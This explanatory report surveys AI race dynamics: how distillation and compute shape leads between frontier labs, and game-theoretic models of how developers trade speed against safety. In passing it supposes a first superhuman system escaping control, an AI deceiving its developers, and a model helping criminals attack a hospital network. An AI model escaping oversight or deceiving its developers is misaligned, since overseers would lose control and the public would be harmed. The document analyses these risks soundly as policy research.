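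The limits of distillation are clearer. A small model can hold only so much of what its teacher knows:

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
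| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

In the MATH column, a model with a fifth of its teacher's parameters scores nearly as well as the teacher, but in the other columns it loses about a third of its score. Judging a distilled model by MATH alone can therefore make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

Two other limits on distillation matter more for leadership. Lambert argues that a model learns to reason across many settings mainly through its own large-scale trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice environments and pay for reinforcement learning. A leader can also refuse to sell its best model, or sell it only to chosen customers, so that followers cannot distil it.

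These three verdicts are Ho's grounds for doubting that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The training compute table suggests how much the routes can still achieve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 about eight and a half months later, with roughly a seventh of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed to match an existing model falls about 15-fold a year, close to the 16-fold median that MIRI found across many models. This has kept DeepSeek close behind the leaders but has not yet put it among them.

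### Why company histories can't settle the question

Only five companies have published estimates of total compute, so one unusual decision, such as Meta's hiring spree or xAI's choice to rent out a data centre, can change the apparent relationship between compute and rank. When scores are within a couple of points of each other, the ranking also depends on the date, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 154.6 to 152.6 across three versions of the data, although the model itself did not change, and GPT-5.5 Pro rose by more than two points over the same versions. The lead that Anthropic took in June was smaller than either shift.

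Success also leads to more spending. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, though it counts sales through cloud platforms more generously than OpenAI does. Both companies used the money to buy compute, and You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which leads to better models.

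The order of events at Anthropic is fairly clear. In November 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.5, which made its coding agents much more useful. Revenue more than tripled in the following quarter, and the large increases in compute spending came after that. Someone who saw only the company's top rank and enormous compute spending in late 2026 might conclude that the spending explained the rank. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so they have less compute partly because of lower revenue, not only because of a chip shortage.

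Outsiders cannot always test the best models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Fable 5 was also hard to measure because its safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so its published score reflects both models.

Release dates have the same weakness. Ho points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If so, DeepSeek was further behind than the release dates suggest. The lags in this section are between public releases, so they understate the lag between laboratories whenever the leader holds its models back longer than its followers do.

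## Models in which developers choose once between speed and safety

A lead of a few months matters for safety only if the leader uses some of that time to be careful. Company histories can't show whether leaders would do that with a bigger lead, because nobody can run the same contest twice. Researchers therefore use game theory to work out what each developer would do if it chose its best response to the others. In the simplest models, all developers decide once, at the same time, how much speed to give up for safety.

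### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the winner's safety level is everybody's chance of avoiding disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

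Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, capability usually decides the race. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking a little more risk than the rest.

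Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem, choose the same s, and win with probability 1/n. Consider one team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth s(1 − e), with its own, worth s, so the gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain and the cost are equal:

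se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

with 1 as the maximum. When e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5 and it is 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team pays for its recklessness only when it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, while the benefit of cutting a corner stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this ignorance was close to reality, since developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers today can see each other's benchmark scores and read estimates of each other's chips, so a second version of the model, in which capabilities are public, probably describes them better.

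### Why a lead leaves room for caution

Suppose the leader's capability is Δ above that of the second-ranked team, and that everybody knows it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can afford exactly that much:

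leader's safety = Δ/e

again with a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses safety 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At a lead of 0.6 it is 40%.

With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so at e = 1 the probability of disaster is 2/3, up from 1/2 when the teams knew nothing. The table gives the probability for other cases with μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas, including a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability.

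| Enmity (e) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The often-quoted figures of 50% and 80% assume e = 1, which is extreme for companies. It would mean that OpenAI's managers thought a safe and successful Anthropic would be as bad for them as a catastrophe. At e = 0.2, teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals' take no risk. Information then affects risk more than the number of teams does, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, starts cutting corners on safety.

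Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take risks with safety, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

Because safety in this model equals the lead divided by enmity, whatever determines the size of a lead also affects safety. Full safety lowers a developer's score by one point, so a one-point lead corresponds to the time that full precautions would take. If they would take six months and e = 1, a lead as long as the year that GPT-4 spent at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index would leave time for all of them. A three-month lead, like o1's, would leave time for about half. In the model, compute that rivals can't buy and methods that work best in very large training runs leave room for caution, because they make leads large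 and lasting. Anything that lets rivals catch up fast, such as distillation, published methods or staff who change employers, takes that room away.

In these models, the danger depends on the gap between the first and second developers, not on how much developers spend. Two rich companies as close together as OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be in as much danger as two poor companies with the same gap.

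The result also depends on the assumption that the leader gains nothing by winning by a wider margin, so it turns its whole lead into safety. A real company could instead use its lead to earn more money or get further ahead. The model also fixes capability before the race starts, so a cautious leader's advantage never shrinks while it runs tests.

### How many competitors

Economists disagree about whether a race between ten developers would be more dangerous than a race between two. Their answers depend on what kind of disaster they have in mind.

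*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once it arrives is higher.

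They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that size, the expected value is positive. A made-up example shows how racing at a negative expected value can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, doom is worth −100 to each firm, and whoever wins has a 60% chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and losing is worth −0.6 × 100 = −60. If two equal firms both race, each can expect −40, which is better than the −60 from sitting out while the other races. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

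In this example, each firm would also stay out if it were sure that the other would, because 0 is better than −20. The firms race because they don't trust each other, not because the prize is so attractive. This fits another result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Developers who could watch each other over time, as in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, might build that trust, but here each firm decides only once.

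*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of when to invest. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. UChicago Harris suggests that this kind of trap explains why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Another possible, simpler explanation is that each executive thinks his own company would be more careful than the others.

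Polborn's earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached a different conclusion about the number of players. In its model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. If any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players enter a contest in which looser restrictions give a better chance of winning. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium everyone chooses the same level, which is set by the player who most wants to win.

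In Polborn's worked example, where risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium is

P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

N is the number of players, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology. Suppose the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe (π = 0.1). With α = 3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% for two players, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. With α = 30, where a slight edge nearly decides the contest, the risks are 42%, 32% and 21%. Risk is highest with two players, and a third lowers it slightly, although a single developer would be safer still.

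The two kinds of model differ in who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can, so a reckless team usually escapes the consequences by losing. In Polborn's model, any player can, so each bears the full consequences of its own recklessness whether it wins or not. Polborn writes that a player's death is equally bad for it however many others die. As the number of players grows, a small cut in safety gains each one less, because it has more rivals to beat.

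Which assumption fits depends on the danger. If the worry is that the first superhuman system escapes control, only the winner's precautions matter, and the pessimism about having more developers looks right. If it is that somebody uses a released model to build a weapon, any developer can cause the harm. Polborn's result is fragile even in this second case. It assumes that all the technologies share one threshold, so that five reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. If five developers each ran a separate 2% risk, the total would be almost 10%. The result also holds the most reckless player's motives fixed as the field grows, but in practice each additional company might be more reckless than the rest.

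### More resources and cheaper compute

Governments can change the cost of compute, through subsidies, taxes and export controls, more easily than they can change how much companies distrust each other. Changing that cost could either improve or reduce safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the chance of doom in markets smaller than the critical size and raises it in larger ones. Dziuda explains that in a small market, extra resources let firms pursue both safety and new capability. In a crowded market, firms are presumably racing mainly to stop others from winning, so they use the extra resources to race faster. A tax on compute could therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

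Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a similar ambiguity by another route. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × (performance compute)^β

safety: s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^−θ

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B are constants, and α and β set how well each kind of work scales with compute. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

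When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both speed and safety. If a developer doubles both, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). So for identical developers, cheaper compute makes the world safer when θ is below α/β and less safe when θ is above it. If α = β = 0.5, both kinds of work scale with the square root of compute. Doubling the compute for both then raises a 90% chance of safety to about 91.5% if θ = 0.5, and lowers it to about 88.3% if θ = 1.5.

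No one has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size, which is some reason to think θ might be low. But that study tested whether a chatbot behaves politely and refuses bad requests, and making sure that a very capable system isn't deceiving its developers may scale quite differently.

Their results for unequal developers support the link between having a lead and being cautious. If a government gives one developer a large enough subsidy, the chance of a disaster falls towards zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. When the trade-off is fairly steep, subsidizing the more productive developer is also safer than subsidizing the one behind, since closing the gap leads both to cut corners on safety. When the trade-off is very steep, a moderate subsidy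 to either one is worse than none. The result for a very large subsidy assumes that winning is the only reward, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. A developer that also gained from performance itself would spend some of the subsidy on performance.

Helping the more careful developer is not always the safest choice. Jensen and colleagues tried defining the careful developer as the one that would lose more from a disaster. In many of their cases, subsidising that developer left the world less safe than giving the same subsidy to its rival. The careful developer's advantage pushed the rival into taking more risks, which the careful developer couldn't offset. When the rival received the subsidy instead, it felt less pressure, and the careful developer kept more of its safety spending while behind.

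Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values. They describe the patterns as robust observations, not mathematically proven results.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition can also make developers too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model only the timing of release, not spending on safety. Two firms each have a finished product that may be unsafe. They can release it now, or test it for a period and then release it if the tests find no problem. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays a liability and withdraws it. If the product is safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

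Consider a case with illustrative numbers. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the two share the same flaws. Tests catch every flaw. A safe product with no competitor earns 1 per period, the liability is also 1, and a firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market. These are one firm's expected profits:

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.175 | 0.305 |
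| Test first | 0.045 | 0.225 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release and earn 0.175 each, although they would earn 0.225 each if both tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

If the first firm keeps only 70% of the market, a firm earns 0.215 by releasing alone, less than the 0.225 it earns when both test. Each firm will then test if it expects the other to test, but will release now if it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute this version to fear of missing out. At 60%, both firms test regardless of what they expect each other to do.

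Similar technology makes the race more likely. If the two products in the example had independent flaws, a 90% head start would no longer be enough to make a firm release whatever its rival did. If the flaws are shared, one product is safe whenever the other is, so the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, which is when a head start helps. Frontier developers all train transformers in similar ways, so their products probably share flaws.

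Firms wait too long when tests are poor and the head start is small. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 60%, the tests catch three quarters of flaws, and the first firm keeps 55% of the market. A firm that releases alone earns 0.02, while the one that waits and watches earns 0.18. Both wait, each hoping the other will find out whether the technology works, and earn about 0.07 each. They would have earned 0.10 each if both had released.

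That delay lowers the firms' profits, but Choi and colleagues find that society is best off if nobody releases early when a catastrophe would be very damaging socially and the two periods count about equally. In their model, the harm ends when the firm withdraws its product, but a firm can't withdraw an open-weight AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A big lead can encourage caution even though a bigger advantage for the leader causes the race in this model, because a lead that a developer already has differs from the reward for getting one. A developer that is safely ahead can wait without losing its place, but one that is level with its rival, and believes that whoever goes first will stay first, expects to remain behind if it waits. Rapid copying reduces both the lead and the reward. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, if copying halved the lead and also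 halved how much a rival's victory hurts, the leader's safety wouldn't change. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend public support for open-weight models to shrink the reward for going first, whereas considering only the size of the existing lead would lead to the opposite recommendation.

### The assumptions behind the results

All of these models assume that being careful makes development slower or harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as fact that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. This is true for present systems, but the known burdens are modest. A developer with a short lead could absorb OpenAI's two-week pause and its extra compute for monitoring. The danger in the models comes from precautions that would take many months, and nobody knows whether future systems will need them.

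Safety and performance can also go together. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are both capable and safe, and their model allows for this by letting θ be negative. But the market gives developers much less reason to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, because customers can't notice it the way they notice a chatbot that makes things up.

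The size of the prize matters even more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is always the best response to a rival, partly because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely. The record so far supports this doubt. Anthropic brought in a lot of money in the first half of 2026, multiplying its revenue, while its models mostly trailed OpenAI's.

In these models, risk falls sharply when losing the race does a team less harm. In the first version of *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams and μ = 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely and triples each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.75. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on that model to study a commitment by developers to share very large profits, and finds that developers often gain by making it, especially when the race is dangerous. But developers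 act on what they expect, not on past revenue. If they think AI will soon do most AI research, they may believe that a small lead could become permanent, and would then behave as though the winner takes everything.

Finally, in most of these models a disaster hurts every developer equally, though many plausible accidents would not. If one company's model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, that company would face lawsuits and lose customers, perhaps to its rivals. This risk gives it a private reason to be careful that is missing from these models. But most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and the company would ignore that part unless the law made it pay.

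Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm without competitors should pay D/(1 + C) after an accident, where D is the damage to society and C is what customers gain for every dollar of the firm's profit. If customers gain $3 per dollar of profit and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the firm should owe $25 billion. Charging it the full $100 billion would make it too cautious, because it doesn't collect the customers' share of the benefits. With two firms, they find that liability alone isn't enough, because the reward for going first can still start a race.

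*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability would discourage developers even from gambling with human extinction, because the same failure of control could cause either a survivable accident or extinction, and a developer can't tell in advance which. This deterrent works only if the developer could pay for the survivable accident, because a company that would go bankrupt long before covering the damage has little reason to care how much larger the damage gets.

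## Models in which developers watch each other and can slow down

Developers choose between speed and safety repeatedly as they train and release models for years. They follow each other's results and can change course at any point. If one developer slows down, its rivals might therefore slow down in response, which can't happen in a theoretical model where all developers choose once, at the same time.

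Some executives say they would slow down if their competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and analyze why such a pause is difficult.

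### Two firms that can stop for good

In their model, two firms develop the same technology at the same speed, and each can stop but not restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, comes only from the more advanced firm's progress and disappears once both firms have stopped.

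In one version, a firm's profit is

profit = e^(αt − βu)

where t is how far the firm has developed its technology and u is how far its rival has. Continuing for a short time dt raises all of the firm's future profit by a fraction α × dt. It also destroys all of that profit with probability λ × dt, where λ is the hazard. A firm whose rival has already stopped therefore continues while λ is below α, and stops when the two are equal.

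Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year. Both firms stop after 5.8 years, when the hazard has reached 0.5 a year. The probability of a disaster by then is 68%. If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop when the hazard reached α − β, or 0.25, because each would take into account the profit it costs the other. That happens after four years, with a 39% probability of disaster. This probability is still very high because the firms count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits.

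Neither firm goes past 5.8 years, because each can see the other. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too, since continuing alone is no longer worth the risk.

### Late news and mistrust

News of a rival's decision may arrive late. A firm that stops first then loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, never stopping becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. With a constant hazard above α, the critical average delay is

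(λ − α + β) / (rα)

where r is the rate at which the firms discount future profits. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, the critical delay is 15 years. With a hazard of 0.6 it would be seven. AI companies follow each other much more closely than that, so late news alone seems a small obstacle. With shorter delays the firms do eventually stop, though somewhat late, because each would prefer to stop second. When news travels fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

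Mistrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each firm might be one that never stops, for example because its managers don't believe in the danger. A rational firm could stop first and hope that its rival is also rational and will follow. Alternatively, both could agree to stop at the same moment, but then each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also shortens the wait for confirmation, which makes waiting more tempting and undermines the agreement to stop together.

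As a result, outcomes can get worse before they get better as monitoring improves. The table uses the same illustrative values and assumes each firm thinks its rival has about an 8% chance of being rational.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
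| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay; with instant news, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 30% |

A firm that gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational is extremely distrustful. At 50%, it would be willing to stop first even if the news took almost seven years to arrive. But these thresholds are low because the example assumes a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing, so a firm gives up little by stopping. With instant news, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is at least 5% likely to be rational. At a hazard of 0.6, that threshold is 13%.

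One important assumption here is that the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then continues as long as α is greater than the hazard's growth rate per unit of time divided by r + λ, so a hazard that is high but no longer rising can't stop the race. Because firms already facing a severe risk have less future profit to protect, an equal increase in the hazard at every stage makes them race longer.

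The other assumption is that stopping is permanent. If a firm can start again, its rival has less reason to trust a stop, but each firm might also hold back because it knows the other could restart.

### Pacing with safety research

In a second model, from September 2026, the same two economists let each firm change its speed at any moment, up to a full speed of 1. A safety threshold for AI capability rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no hazard while the most capable AI model is below the threshold, and above it the hazard increases with the gap. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means that both firms move along the threshold at speed g.

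The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing forever exactly as profitable as it is under the real, rising one. There are three possibilities:

- **Only racing.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. Racing makes their profits grow faster by this amount even when both race, so they prefer racing together to pacing together.
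- **Either racing or pacing.** If the effective hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to.
- **Only pacing.** If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g, the speed of safety research, were 0.9 instead, they would drop to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms would then lose little growth by pacing, and a much smaller danger would be enough to sustain it. But the speed of safety research is fixed in this model, so the firms can't raise it by spending more.

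The middle range fits what Hassabis and Amodei said, since both firms would be better off pacing but neither can make that happen alone. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts slightly ahead. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the leader gains by waiting for it. If the follower will race regardless, a leader that waits and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than one that never slowed down. Because that loss is so small, a modest penalty for racing might change the leader's choice.

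In this model, the follower races until the two are level, so the leader has to give up its lead to get cooperation. It will do this only if the safety threshold is close enough. If safety research is far behind, waiting would take too long and the leader races forever, so firms that want to slow down have a better chance if they start early. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader could use its lead for caution and still win.

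### Models that rivals can't see

Developers delay the release of some finished models. In a variant of the September model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its new model. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and then keeps the lead it has built.

Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is below a limit that depends on the danger. The table gives this limit for α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, with a hazard that is constant above the threshold.

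| Hazard | Possible outcomes when firms see everything | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Profit gain from racing secretly for that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any | Any |

When the hazard is 0.6, a 9% profit gain from cheating is enough to break the agreement. When the hazard is 0.9, the firms tolerate a lag seven times as long as at 0.6, because a cheater is more afraid of the disaster. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is real but moderate. With any lag, racing together is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, although this result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium.

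The two economists suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

### Three racing developers and a common rule

Neither model shows how much time might be lost to competition in practice. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this for a future period of very fast progress, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field.

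Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share throughout. It spends 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the hazard of every later model. If any developer's model causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves the odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

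In Gan's main scenario, three competing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint profit would set the same share for all of them, 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months with a 6% probability of catastrophe. That delay of more than four years would be hard to enforce. If the rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, the best share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

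The research share has to fall that far because the developers' compute doubles every six months in the model. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays completion by only about four months. A developer that slows down also reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had.

### The hurdle for one more month

Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months with a quantity called the hurdle. Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). The hurdle is how much one more month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard before a developer accepts the delay. For N competing developers it is

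hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first part, r, discounts future profits by 0.25% a month, because a developer would rather have its profits sooner. A common rule includes only this part.

The second part, (N − 1)r, comes from the shared hazard. When a developer speeds up, it bears only 1/N of the extra danger, and the other developers bear the rest. It therefore needs N times as much benefit from a delay as it would if it bore all of the danger.

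The third part, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the contest. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With three developers, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. For any number of developers, the prize is three times what each surviving developer keeps whether or not it wins.

| | Discounting (% a month) | Shared hazard (% a month) | Contest (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute on research | Months | Catastrophe |
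|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two developers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

With a hurdle of 8.3% a month, a month's delay by everyone has to cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a cut of that size lowers it to about 73%. Under the common rule, developers accept another month's delay if it lowers the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point.

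In this table, the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, so the risk rises only because each developer spends a larger share on research. Gan also tried giving each developer a fixed hazard of its own. Adding developers can then lower the share each spends on research, but the total risk still rose at every step from one developer to five. This result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and disagrees with Polborn.

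The contest accounts for most of the hurdle, but its effect on the risk depends on whether developers already count the full danger of their own research. If Gan removes the contest from the three-developer case and leaves the shared hazard, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer already counts the full danger, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap, so the average is 65%. The contest and the shared hazard amplify each other, because a developer that ignores most of the danger reacts more strongly to any reward for speed.

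### Assumed inputs

The 18 months, the 75% probability and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These numbers are the group's judgments, not measurements of AI companies, and so is its estimate that strict safety rules would cut the probability to about 40%. Gan uses that estimate to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

The strength of the contest is even less of a finding, because Gan assumed that competing developers put half of their compute into research and then chose κ to produce that result. At that share, a month of delay is worth 8.3%, but discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. Half is close to OpenAI's research share in 2025, well before the period in the model. The comparison between 18 and 69 months helps show how the parts of the model interact, but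 it isn't useful as a forecast.

The calibration also fails for some plausible inputs, meaning that no value of κ makes developers settle on 50%. One such input is a period shorter than about 13 months. Delay lets safety knowledge grow but exposes the world to dangerous models for longer. A shorter period spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous. With a nine-month period, the danger from exposure is 6.4% a month, compared with 2.6% in the main scenario, while the benefit from knowledge hardly changes. If κ stays at 0.075, the developers race at the maximum 95% and finish in seven months.

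The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% needed to offset discounting and the shared hazard without any contest. The developers would then go beyond 50% even with no prize for arriving early. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. These estimates aren't for a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but they are close enough to the threshold to make this failure a real concern. At 25%, which Gan also reports, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%.

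These results also depend on AI becoming safer over time. If safety knowledge didn't grow, delay would only add exposure to risk, and developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were competing or following a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh's September model similarly assumes that the safety threshold rises without any effort from the firms.

### Restraint, openness and more safety work

If one of the three developers cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06% and the other two don't have to follow, Gan calculates that the rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. It stays that high because two fast developers are still enough to cause a catastrophe. Most of the fall comes from the restrained developer itself, since the probability would have been about 61% even if its rivals hadn't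 slowed at all.

The rivals' response could even make things worse. For small amounts of restraint, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps anyway. This threshold is 3 with three developers, which is the ratio Gan assumes, and 8 with four.

This pessimism comes partly from the model's assumption that each developer picks one research share for the whole period, so rivals can't reward restraint by slowing down later or punish a developer that breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, rivals can do both, and a leader's slowdown sometimes leads to lasting cooperation. One company's restraint is more useful if its rivals can see it and have time to respond.

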